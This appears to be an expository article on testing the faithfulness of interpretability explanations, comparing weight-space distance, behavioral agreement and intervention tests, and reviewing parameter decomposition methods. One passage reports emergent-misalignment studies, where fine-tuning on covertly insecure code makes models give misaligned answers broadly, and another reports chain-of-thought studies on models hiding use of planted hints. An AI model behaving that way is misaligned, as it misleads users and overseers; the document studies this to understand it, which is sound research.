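# Closeness in Weights and Agreement in Behavior as Tests of Faithful Explanation

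## Faithful explanations and the tests for them

An explanation of an AI model is faithful to the degree that it describes how the model really produces its outputs. Developers of modern AI systems choose a general architecture and run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. They do not design the inner workings step by step, so they do not know what method the trained system uses. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such systems, try to work that method out. Their explanations might be wrong, so they test them, and an explanation can pass some tests and fail others.

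### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a function made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, or parameters, then adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The values the units compute are called activations, and they change from one input to the next.

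Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, works with a network small enough to write on one line. It computes the absolute value of a number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For the input −3, the unit that multiplies by 1 produces 0, the unit that multiplies by −1 produces 3, and the output is their sum, 3. The values 0 and 3 are the activations. The weights are the factors 1 and −1 that multiply the input, together with the factors of 1 that multiply each unit's result before the sum. They stay the same for every input. A language model does this kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale and ends with a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next.

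The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. An explanation also has a distribution, because researchers build it on a particular set of inputs. This set is often much narrower than the training distribution, such as sentences of a single pattern. Inputs of the same kind are in-distribution for the explanation, and all others are off-distribution.

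A researcher who has the model can see all of these numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it strange that someone with this access can read every weight, repeat any run exactly and change any value, yet still not understand what the network is doing. A printout of the weights would describe the model with perfect accuracy but wouldn't help anyone understand it. A useful explanation has to leave out details, and any of those details may matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and argue for measuring faithfulness by degrees.

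### KL divergence

Measuring by degrees often means comparing two sets of probabilities, and the usual measure is the KL divergence. Suppose the target model (the model that someone wants to explain) answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, while the explanation predicts 0.6 and 0.4. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weight it by the target model's probability, and add up:

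$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

Identical distributions give zero. The order matters: with the explanation's probabilities in first place the result is 0.311.

A cruder measure is whether the target model and the explanation favor the same answer. Here both favor "yes". But if the target model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the explanation gives them 0.49 and 0.51, they favor different answers even though the KL divergence is below 0.001. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point to this pattern as one reason why two ways of scoring the same outputs can rank explanations differently.

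### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg stress the difference between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They credit this distinction to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that reads well but is false. That may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will act on it.

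Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation.

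A faithful explanation can also look wrong. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. The explanations pointed partly to the left/right markers that technicians place on the film, which no radiologist would accept as a sign of disease. Yet when the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and a healthy patient's films, the networks' outputs shifted much more than when they swapped equally large patches chosen at random. The explanations were therefore right that the networks used the markers, even though this made no medical sense. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. If the researchers had graded the explanations by how medically sensible they looked, they would have rejected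 the accurate part. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgments of quality kept out of faithfulness tests.

### The forms an explanation can take

Some explanations are small, readable models, such as decision trees, that researchers train to imitate the target model. LIME, a popular method, fits such a model to the target's behavior around a single input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) object in *Causal Abstraction* that LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave alike, however different they are inside.

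A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behavior. Geng and colleagues work with a published circuit of 963 connections for choosing the right name at the end of a sentence, and another of eight components for predicting a letter of an acronym. To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those signals with zeros, averages or values recorded on another input.

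A replacement model replaces part of the network with something easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to predict the outputs of a layer and later layers from the first layer's input. It does this with few active features, which are units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original.

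In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a model's weights into components, each meant to hold one mechanism. A single component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if that knowledge is spread over several layers. The components are parameter-faithful if they add up to the target model's weights.

Finally, a language model can give a verbal account, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards.

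The form of an explanation determines which tests can be applied to it. A sentence such as "the model relied on the date in the second paragraph" has no weights to subtract from the model's and no activations to set to zero. Someone must first turn it into predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models read a model's explanation and guess its answers to altered questions, a measure known as simulatability. The score then depends on the reader as well as on the explanation. A decision tree produces outputs without a reader's help, but its numbers have no counterparts in the network. A transcoder has weights, but not the same number in the same arrangement as the network, so they can't be subtracted either. A circuit keeps the target model's own weights, so its distance from the model only reflects how much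 the researchers removed. Weight components and second networks of the same architecture are therefore the natural candidates for comparing weights.

### Four tests

Let $M$ be the target model, with weights $\theta_M$ and output $M(x)$ on an input $x$. Let $E$ be the explanation, with weights $\theta_E$ if it has any, and let $E(x)$ be the output it gives for $x$ or that someone predicts from it. Let $d$ be a measure of the difference between outputs, such as the KL divergence.

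The distance in weights, $\lVert \theta_M - \theta_E \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights in $\theta_M$ and $\theta_E$.

Agreement on familiar inputs is the average of $d(M(x), E(x))$ over inputs from $D$, the distribution researchers used to build the explanation. A low average means close agreement.

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is the same average over a different distribution $D'$. These inputs may come from a new source, or they may be counterfactual, meaning that each input $x'$ is a copy of a familiar input $x$ with one deliberate change. If the model's output changes between $x$ and $x'$, the explanation's output should change in the same way.

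A test of response to intervention compares $M_i(x)$ with $E_j(x)$, where $i$ is a deliberate change to the target model's activations or weights and $j$ is the corresponding change to the explanation. The test requires a stated correspondence between parts of the model and parts of the explanation. In one common version, the interchange intervention, the experimenter overwrites an activation with the value it takes on another input.

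| Test | What it compares | Access it needs | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in weights | The two sets of weights | All the target model's weights, and an explanation with weights of the same shape | At zero, the two are the same network; at a small distance, only that the numbers are close |
| Agreement on familiar inputs | Outputs on inputs like those behind the explanation | Permission to run the target model | The explanation predicts the model on inputs of that kind |
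| Agreement on unfamiliar or counterfactual inputs | Outputs on inputs of another kind, or with one thing changed | Permission to run the target model on inputs of the tester's choice | The predictions hold beyond the cases that shaped the explanation, as far as the tester looked |
| Response to intervention | Outputs, and sometimes activations, after matching changes inside both | The ability to read and overwrite the target model's internals, and a map between its parts and the explanation's | The altered parts play the role that the explanation assigns them, for the interventions tried |

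The circuit score, the most common score for circuits, measures agreement between the full model and the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. It is easy to misclassify because ablation is an intervention. Here, though, ablation only makes the circuit run alone, and the full model is left unchanged, so the score measures output agreement, usually on familiar inputs.

### Two programs that sort

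Sorting a list of numbers shows how the tests can give different results. Geiger and colleagues write out bubble sort in full as an example of a causal model. It goes along the list comparing neighbors, swaps any pair whose left member is larger, and starts again from the left until a pass needs no swaps. Selection sort swaps the smallest number into first place, then the smallest of the rest into second place, and continues until the list is sorted. Given 3, 4, 2, 1, both return 1, 2, 3, 4, but after one round bubble sort has 3, 2, 1, 4 in memory and selection sort has 1, 4, 2, 3.

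Suppose the target model is selection sort and someone offers bubble sort as the explanation. Both return the same output for every list, so no choice of inputs, familiar or unfamiliar, can expose the error, but changing the list partway through can. Suppose we run both programs on one ordering of the numbers 1 to 4, pause them after the first round, and overwrite the number in first place with a 9. Bubble sort keeps swapping and returns 1, 2, 4, 9. Selection sort never looks at first place again and returns 9, 2, 3, 4, which is not sorted. The choice of intervention matters, however. If we overwrite the last place instead, both programs return a sorted list, and a tester who checked only whether the outputs were sorted would miss the error.

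These programs have no weights, but their source code can stand in for them. Renaming all the variables in bubble sort changes the text throughout without changing what the program does. Replacing a single "greater than" with "less than" barely alters the text but makes the program sort lists in the opposite order.

Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions behind existing tests, the idea that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The sorting programs are a counterexample to one direction of this claim, since they produce the same outputs by different reasoning. Comparing outputs can still reveal that an explanation has something wrong with it, but an explanation whose outputs match the model's may describe a different method. Olah, who also uses sorting as an illustration, adds that forcing two algorithms to match their memory after every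 step would probably force them to be the same algorithm. Two algorithms are much less likely to agree by accident at intermediate steps than in their final outputs.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery runs the algorithm. The explanation "It sorts the list" describes what a program computes, and it is true of both programs. "It swaps neighbors until nothing is out of order" describes the algorithm, and is false of selection sort.

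### One word for several tests

Papers report results on all of these tests as "faithfulness". In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a circuit is faithful if researchers can ablate everything outside it without changing the model's behavior on the task. Braun and colleagues use the word for components that sum to the original weights, and note that behavioral faithfulness does not imply theirs, since different weights can produce the same behavior. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly a replacement model and the original respond to perturbation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "explanatory faithfulness" by the match between intermediate activations. No single measure underlies these uses. Sun and four co-authors write in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) that there is no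 gold metric where the model's true reasoning is unknown, and that existing metrics are proxies.

Even scores of the same general type can conflict. Geng and colleagues took circuits of equal size from four automated search methods and compared them in pairs. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL-based score reproduced fewer of the full model's answers on fresh prompts. The choice of formula can therefore decide which explanation gets published, but because both scores came from ablated circuits, the result does not show which circuit is closer to the real mechanism.

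In work on chains of thought, "faithfulness" often refers instead to whether the written reasoning states that the model used a hint the experimenter planted in the question. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to grade the reasoning in 10,276 cases where one of twelve models had switched to the answer the hint suggested. A keyword search classified 74.4 percent of the cases as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases the search missed raised the share to 82.6 percent. A separate language model, told to check whether the hint was given as a reason for the answer and not just mentioned in passing, classified 69.7 percent as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the panel and seventh under the stricter judge.

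## What distance between weights does and does not show

A network with a billion weights can be treated as a point in a billion-dimensional space, with each weight as one coordinate. The distance in weights between two networks is then the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between their points. It compares weights position by position and counts every weight equally. However, many different points compute exactly the same function, and at some points a very small change in the weights produces a very different function.

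### Symmetries in a four-weight network

The weights of Olah's absolute-value network, $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, form the point (1, −1, 1, 1), with the two input weights first and the two output weights last.

Swapping the two units gives (−1, 1, 1, 1). The sum has the same two terms in a different order, so every output stays the same, but the point has moved a distance of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. This is a permutation symmetry. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, and all of them compute the same function as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

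ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive number $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a unit's input weight by $c$ and dividing its output weight by $c$ leaves its contribution unchanged. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) recount in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* that Dinh and colleagues used this symmetry in 2017 to criticize a popular family of measures computed from weights. Rescaling can change those measures arbitrarily while the function stays fixed.

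With $c = 100$, the absolute-value network's weights become (100, −100, 0.01, 0.01). They have moved about 140 units, but the network gives the same output for every input. With $c = 10{,}000$, they would move about 14,000 units. So no distance is large enough to prove that two networks of this kind compute different functions.

Changing the first output weight of the rescaled network from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the network's weights only 0.02 units. The output becomes $-0.01 \times 100x = -x$ for positive $x$ and remains $|x| = -x$ for negative $x$, so the network now computes $-x$ for every input. At $x = 1$, this change shifts the output by 2, whereas no change of 0.02 units in the original network shifts it by more than about 0.03.

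Deleting the second unit of the original network, by setting both its weights to zero, moves the network's weights a distance of about 1.41. The output stays the same for positive $x$, where that unit contributed nothing, but falls to 0 for every negative $x$. How much the deletion matters depends on which inputs the network will receive, and the distance contains no information about inputs.

### Training paths and finished models

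These examples are contrived, and training might avoid such cases. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, checked this with image classifiers. They measured the distance between two functions $f$ and $g$ by how far their outputs differ on data:

$$\lVert f - g \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,|f(x) - g(x)|^2\,\right]$$

This function-space distance measures behavioral agreement, since it averages over a stated set of inputs. The team trained one small network design from three random starting points on 5,000 images, and recorded weights and outputs after each pass through the data. The three runs began far apart in weight space and moved further apart, but in function space they began at nearly the same place, followed almost the same path early on and separated only late in training.

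Within a single run, too, a given change in weights usually altered the outputs more early in training than later. From one pass to the next, the change in weights and the change in function were negatively correlated for most of training. The weights' distance from their starting point, however, rose together with the change in function, although the relationship between them shifted as training went on.

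*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Late in training, the squared distance the weights had traveled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The researchers also tracked the log-probabilities each checkpoint gave to 10,000 texts, where squared distance approximates KL divergence. This second squared distance grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps would therefore multiply the squared distance in weights by ten but the divergence in outputs by only about 1.6.

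Kishino and colleagues suggest that the many-to-one map explains the gap. But swapping two units changes the weights abruptly, so a gradual drift also requires directions in which the weights can move with little effect on the outputs. The outputs were stable on one collection of texts, and the researchers did not examine how a change of subject matter would affect this result.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers of about 500,000 weights each on the same data but with different random seeds. The models sorted elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, into rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) and rank 1 (infinitely many). On test curves, pairs of models gave the same answer 99.2 percent of the time on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8 percent. Accuracy alone explains some of this agreement, because two models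 that are each about 99 percent accurate on a two-way choice can disagree on at most about 2 percent of cases. But pairs disagreed on only 0.8 percent on average, so the models must also have shared about half of their mistakes.

Konda then mixed the weights of each of the 1,225 pairs of models in 21 proportions, from all of one model to all of the other, and recorded the lowest accuracy for each pair. The barrier, defined as one minus that accuracy, ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 and averaged 0.556. On average, the worst mixture of two nearly perfect models did worse than a coin toss, with an accuracy of 44 percent.

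The same symmetries can also produce a barrier, which is different from a distance. The networks (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) both compute the absolute value exactly and differ only in the order of their units, but the network halfway between them, (0, 0, 1, 1), returns 0 for every input. Konda did not match the order or scale of the neurons before mixing the models, and notes that large barriers are expected in that case. The barriers are therefore not evidence that the 50 models work differently inside. All 50 learned to direct their first-layer attention mainly to inputs at prime-numbered positions.

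### Small changes with broad effects

Some trained language models contain weights as sensitive as those of the rescaled toy network. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set two of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 13 to 47,951. Its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.6 to 27.0 percent, close to random guessing. The model's largest weights have a magnitude of about 0.83, so the change moved the weights a distance of less than 1.2. Zeroing two of the top weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have a magnitude of about 1.2, moved its weights slightly farther, but perplexity stayed at 12.21.

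Those two deletions broke the model, but a small change can also leave a model fluent while altering its behavior across many subjects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a language model misbehave on unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code.

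The researchers varied how freely fine-tuning could change the weights. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training adds a correction of limited rank to the weight matrices. A rank-1 correction is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so for a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, 10,000 numbers determine all 25 million changes.

The more the weight changes were restricted, the more often the model gave coherent, misaligned answers. With rank-1 corrections, 10.4 percent of its 800 answers were coherent and misaligned. The share fell to 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. It was about 0.3 percent when Drake and Eberstadt let every weight change freely.

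Rank measures how many independent directions a change has, and a rank-1 change can still be long. Drake and Eberstadt therefore tested length separately by repeating the full fine-tuning with a penalty on squared distance from the original weights. As they raised the penalty, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9 percent to zero, and broad misalignment never rose above 1.12 percent. Keeping the change short did not reproduce the effect of the rank-1 corrections, and the researchers conclude that the structure of the change explains the difference better than its size.

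The result may not carry over to other models or data. The 7B and 14B versions of the model showed no peak at low rank, and full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice made the 32B model misbehave in about 22 percent of answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also produced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, this time in Qwen2.5-14B, but found that both the misalignment and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Much of the apparent ease of reversing the misalignment disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

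The number of trained parameters is also a poor guide to the effect of training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes), each scaling a fixed pattern of changes to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 when all 7.6 billion weights were trained. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) also used reinforcement learning, training 10,000 parameters in a smaller Qwen model. Training 10,000 chosen at random raised the score on grade-school word problems from 9.5 to 9.8 percent, while training the 10,000 with the most consistent training signal raised it to 64.2 percent.

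### Aligning neurons and weighting directions

One fix is to remove the symmetries before measuring distance. For the absolute-value network, this means rescaling each unit so that its input weight is 1 or −1, then putting the units in the same order in every network. The original, swapped and rescaled networks all become (1, −1, 1, 1), so the distance between them is zero. The network that computes $-x$ becomes (1, −1, −1, 1), which is at distance 2 from them.

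This is harder in a large network. A layer of 512 units, the size in Konda's models, has more than $10^{1000}$ orderings, so nobody can try them all. Zhang and colleagues also point out that measures corrected for rescaling whole layers can still change when individual neurons are rescaled by different factors. Other redundancies remain even after perfect alignment. Suppose the absolute-value network had two extra units with input weights of 1 and output weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions would cancel for every input, but no reordering or rescaling could make them match a pair of units with zero weights.

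Another repair weights each change by its effect on the outputs. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, describe the usual approximation:

$$D(\theta_0, \theta_1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)^{\top} G\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

$D$ is the average difference between the two networks' outputs over a distribution of data. The matrix $G$ records how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, individually and together. If $D$ is the KL divergence, $G$ is the Fisher information matrix. A method called elastic weight consolidation uses a simpler version that multiplies the squared change in each weight by a single sensitivity for that weight and adds up the results.

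A model's behavior can be much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) built a set of directions from the weight changes of three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The total curvature along these directions, meaning how steeply a measure of behavioral change rises as the weights move, was 6.9 times that of a matched random set. A small step of the same length therefore had, on average, about seven times the effect on that measure.

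But $G$ is an average over inputs, so it depends on which inputs are chosen. In the rescaled absolute-value network, the output's sensitivity to the first output weight is $100x$ for positive $x$ and zero for negative $x$. With inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the formula gives a mean squared difference of 0.67 for the sign change, which is exactly right. With only negative inputs, it gives zero. The table shows how the choice of inputs affects the true output differences.

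| Change to the network | Distance in weights | Distance after alignment | Mean squared output difference, $x$ from −1 to 1 | $x$ from 0 to 1 | $x$ from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 2.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescale by 100 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the first output weight of the rescaled network | 0.02 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Delete the second unit of the original | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |

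Weighting by effect thus turns weight distance into an estimate of behavioral agreement on the chosen inputs, but the estimate is reliable only for small changes to the weights. For the deletion in the last row, the formula predicts 0.67 on inputs from −1 to 1, four times the true value. For the rescaling by 100, which changes no output, it predicts about 3,200. Dhawan and colleagues found that even the exact second-order approximation can perform poorly when used to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. If both models can be run, it may be better to compare their outputs directly. Benjamin and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to estimate function-space distance to within a few percent.

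### When weight distance is informative

Unless the distance between weights is zero, drawing a conclusion about outputs requires a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the weights change. The absolute-value network has such a limit at $x = 1$, where moving the weights by 0.02 can change the output by only about 0.03. After rescaling, the limit is too loose to be useful.

The comparison makes most sense for models with a common starting point, such as a model and its fine-tuned versions. Their neurons begin in the same order and at the same scale, and there is little reason to expect a short fine-tune to reorder them. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that the model's released weights have a norm (their distance from zero) of 1,427, that one fine-tuned version moved 6.34 units from them, and that the ten fine-tuned versions lie between 6.5 and 7.8 units from one another. A gap of 140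 units would be unusually large for two of these fine-tuned versions, but between two models trained from different random seeds it could come entirely from symmetries.

Comparing weights can also show which parts of a model were unchanged by training. After fine-tuning, about 81 percent of the same model's embedding weights, which represent the items in its vocabulary, were identical to the released ones, compared with 5 to 7 percent of the weights in the three layers measured. Any change in behavior must come from the weights that differ.

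The size of a change in weights does not show what the change did. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared models layer by layer before and after training to improve their reasoning. The layers whose weights changed most were not the ones whose internal organization shifted most. Across twelve comparisons, the median rank correlation between weight change and organizational shift was −0.014, practically zero.

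Distance between weights can test an explanation's faithfulness only if the explanation's weights have the same shape as the target model's and correspond to them position by position. A second network trained separately to imitate the target model has its own ordering and scaling of neurons, so its raw distance from the target is weak evidence about its faithfulness. Components that add up to the target model's weights do correspond in this way, so each weight in their sum can be checked against the same weight in the target.

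## Explanations that must add up to the model's weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the originals. The aim is a split in which the network needs only a few components for any one input. The absolute-value network has a natural split:

$$(1, -1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, -1, 0, 1)$$

The first component computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ when run as a network by itself, and the second computes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The first alone gives the right output for the input 3, and the second alone gives it for −3. An explanation of this kind lists the components and which ones the network uses for each input.

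Braun and colleagues did not treat each neuron as a component, because a neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and a computation can be spread over many neurons.

### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in January 2025, trains a set of components toward three goals: they should add up to the target model's weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be simple, involving few layers and low-rank matrices. For the second goal, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then adds together the $k$ components with the largest effects and runs the resulting network. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the same outputs as the target model. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the hidden activations to match,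 because the components could otherwise learn to produce the same outputs by different computations.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. One of these networks computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. But every component was as large as the whole network, so the method required too much computation for real models. The results also depended heavily on $k$, the number of components used per input, and nobody knows that number in advance for a real model.

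*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, which take far less memory than APD's network-sized components. Each subcomponent is the product of a column $\vec{U}$ and a row $\vec{V}^\top$, like a rank-1 correction in LoRA. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $\vec{V}$, its read direction, and adds that multiple of $\vec{U}$, its write direction, to the matrix's output. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into larger components.

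SPD also replaces $k$ with a learned causal importance $g$ for each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay. An importance of 0 means that it should be possible to remove any fraction of it without changing the output. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 0.95 therefore keeps at least 95 percent of its strength, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully on and fully off. Training rewards the masked network for matching the target model's outputs, and a penalty on $g$ pushes as many importances as possible toward zero.

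SPD recovered the mechanisms of all three APD toy networks and of two harder ones on which APD had struggled or failed. But the two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. APD split its output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that always worked together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one component of rank 50. They think APD's result came from a bad choice of $k$. SPD also produced about one subcomponent per function when they set the penalty on importance too high, although the masked network then matched the target model poorly. Both methods train their pieces to add up to the same matrix, so this requirement cannot show whether the matrix contains 100 mechanisms or one.

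### A sum that is exact by construction

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and applied it to a small language model. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top} + \Delta, \qquad \text{where } \Delta = W - \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

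The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the first equation is true for any subcomponents at all. We could fill every $\vec{U}$ and $\vec{V}$ with random numbers, and the sum would still match every weight exactly. The same trick works for the absolute-value network:

$$(1, -1, 1, 1) = (5, 7, 0, 2) + (-4, -8, 1, -1)$$

These two components are parameter-faithful because they add up to the weights, but they don't show how the network computes an absolute value. The sum is informative only if the remainder, $\Delta$, is small and the network works without it. VPD therefore penalizes the size of $\Delta$ and assigns it an importance of zero on every input.

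Subcomponents can add up exactly to a model's weights and still compute something the model does not. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one about a basketball player and one about a golfer. Two sentences need only a small part of the model, so most subcomponents were unused. The researchers warn that training can add new computation to these spare subcomponents, which then reproduce the outputs through a mechanism that the original model lacks. To make this harder, they masked only some of the layers at a time, so that the spare subcomponents could not rely on one another.

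### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case of invented components. Each training input $x$ gets a made-up component $\theta_x$ that gives the target model's output on $x$ when it runs alone. This component has importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on all other inputs. One last component equals the target model's weights minus the sum of all the others, and it has importance 0 everywhere.

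This decomposition adds up exactly to the weights, reproduces every training output and uses one component per input, but it is a lookup table of the training data. Someone could build it from the target model's outputs and a copy of its weights for the final subtraction, without studying any of the model's computations. It would not generalize to new inputs.

A two-entry version for the absolute-value network shows what goes wrong. Suppose the training inputs are 3 and −2, and take these components:

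$$\theta_3 = (0, 1, 0, 1), \qquad \theta_{-2} = (-1, 0, 1, 0), \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} = (2, -2, 0, 0)$$

They add up to (1, −1, 1, 1). Alone, $\theta_3$ correctly turns 3 into 3, and $\theta_{-2}$ correctly turns −2 into 2. But $\theta_3$ produces its output through the second unit, which outputs zero in the real network when the input is 3, so the explanation attributes the answer to the wrong unit.

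The error appears when we leave some of the supposedly unused components switched on:

| Components switched on for the input 3 | Resulting weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_3$ | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| $\theta_3$ and $\theta_{-2}$ | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| $\theta_3$ and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ | (2, −1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| All three | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 3 |

If $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ played no part on this input, its presence could not change the output from 3 to 0. Testing only the first and last rows would have missed this. The natural split, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1), passes in every case. For the input 3, the output is still 3 whatever fraction of the second component stays on.

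Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require every subset of components that includes the important ones to give the target model's output. They call decompositions that meet this requirement mechanistically faithful. The requirement is narrower than using the same internal steps as the target model, so "the any-combination test" is a more exact name for it. This test is stricter than checking the output only after removing all the unimportant components at once. Two components might cancel each other, like the extra units with output weights of 5 and −5 in the previous section. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the test counts both as important.

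If a decomposition passes the any-combination test, researchers can also combine its explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the model's output on a sentence about chemistry and another explains its output on a sentence about law. A network with both sets switched on will still give the right output on both sentences. Researchers could then build up from single sentences to whole topics. They couldn't do this with a lookup table, because its entries interfere with one another.

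The lookup table also undercuts an argument for APD. Braun and colleagues reasoned that a decomposition could not split a mechanism into ever narrower pieces, because the pieces would no longer add up to the original weights. But an extra component that is never active can always make up the difference, and APD's complexity penalty applies only to active components. The requirement that pieces do no harm when switched on for other inputs is what rules out the narrow ones.

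This test falls under response to intervention, one of the four tests. The experimenter removes components from the target model's weights, and the explanation predicts that the output will stay the same. A pass supports the claim that the removed components are not needed on that input. The test does not check any account of what the needed components do.

### Masks and losses

With 100 unimportant components there are already $2^{100}$ ways to switch them on and off, before counting partial removals. VPD therefore checks a sample of masks, each between the subcomponent's importance $g_c$ and 1. It measures the damage by the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and masked networks:

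$$D_{KL}\big(f(x \mid W) \parallel f(x \mid W'(m))\big), \qquad m_c \in [g_c, 1]$$

Some masks are random, as in SPD. An optimizer searches for the others, adjusting them step by step to increase the divergence as much as possible. The researchers added this adversarial search because random masks had been misleading. In decompositions trained without it, they could find permitted masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

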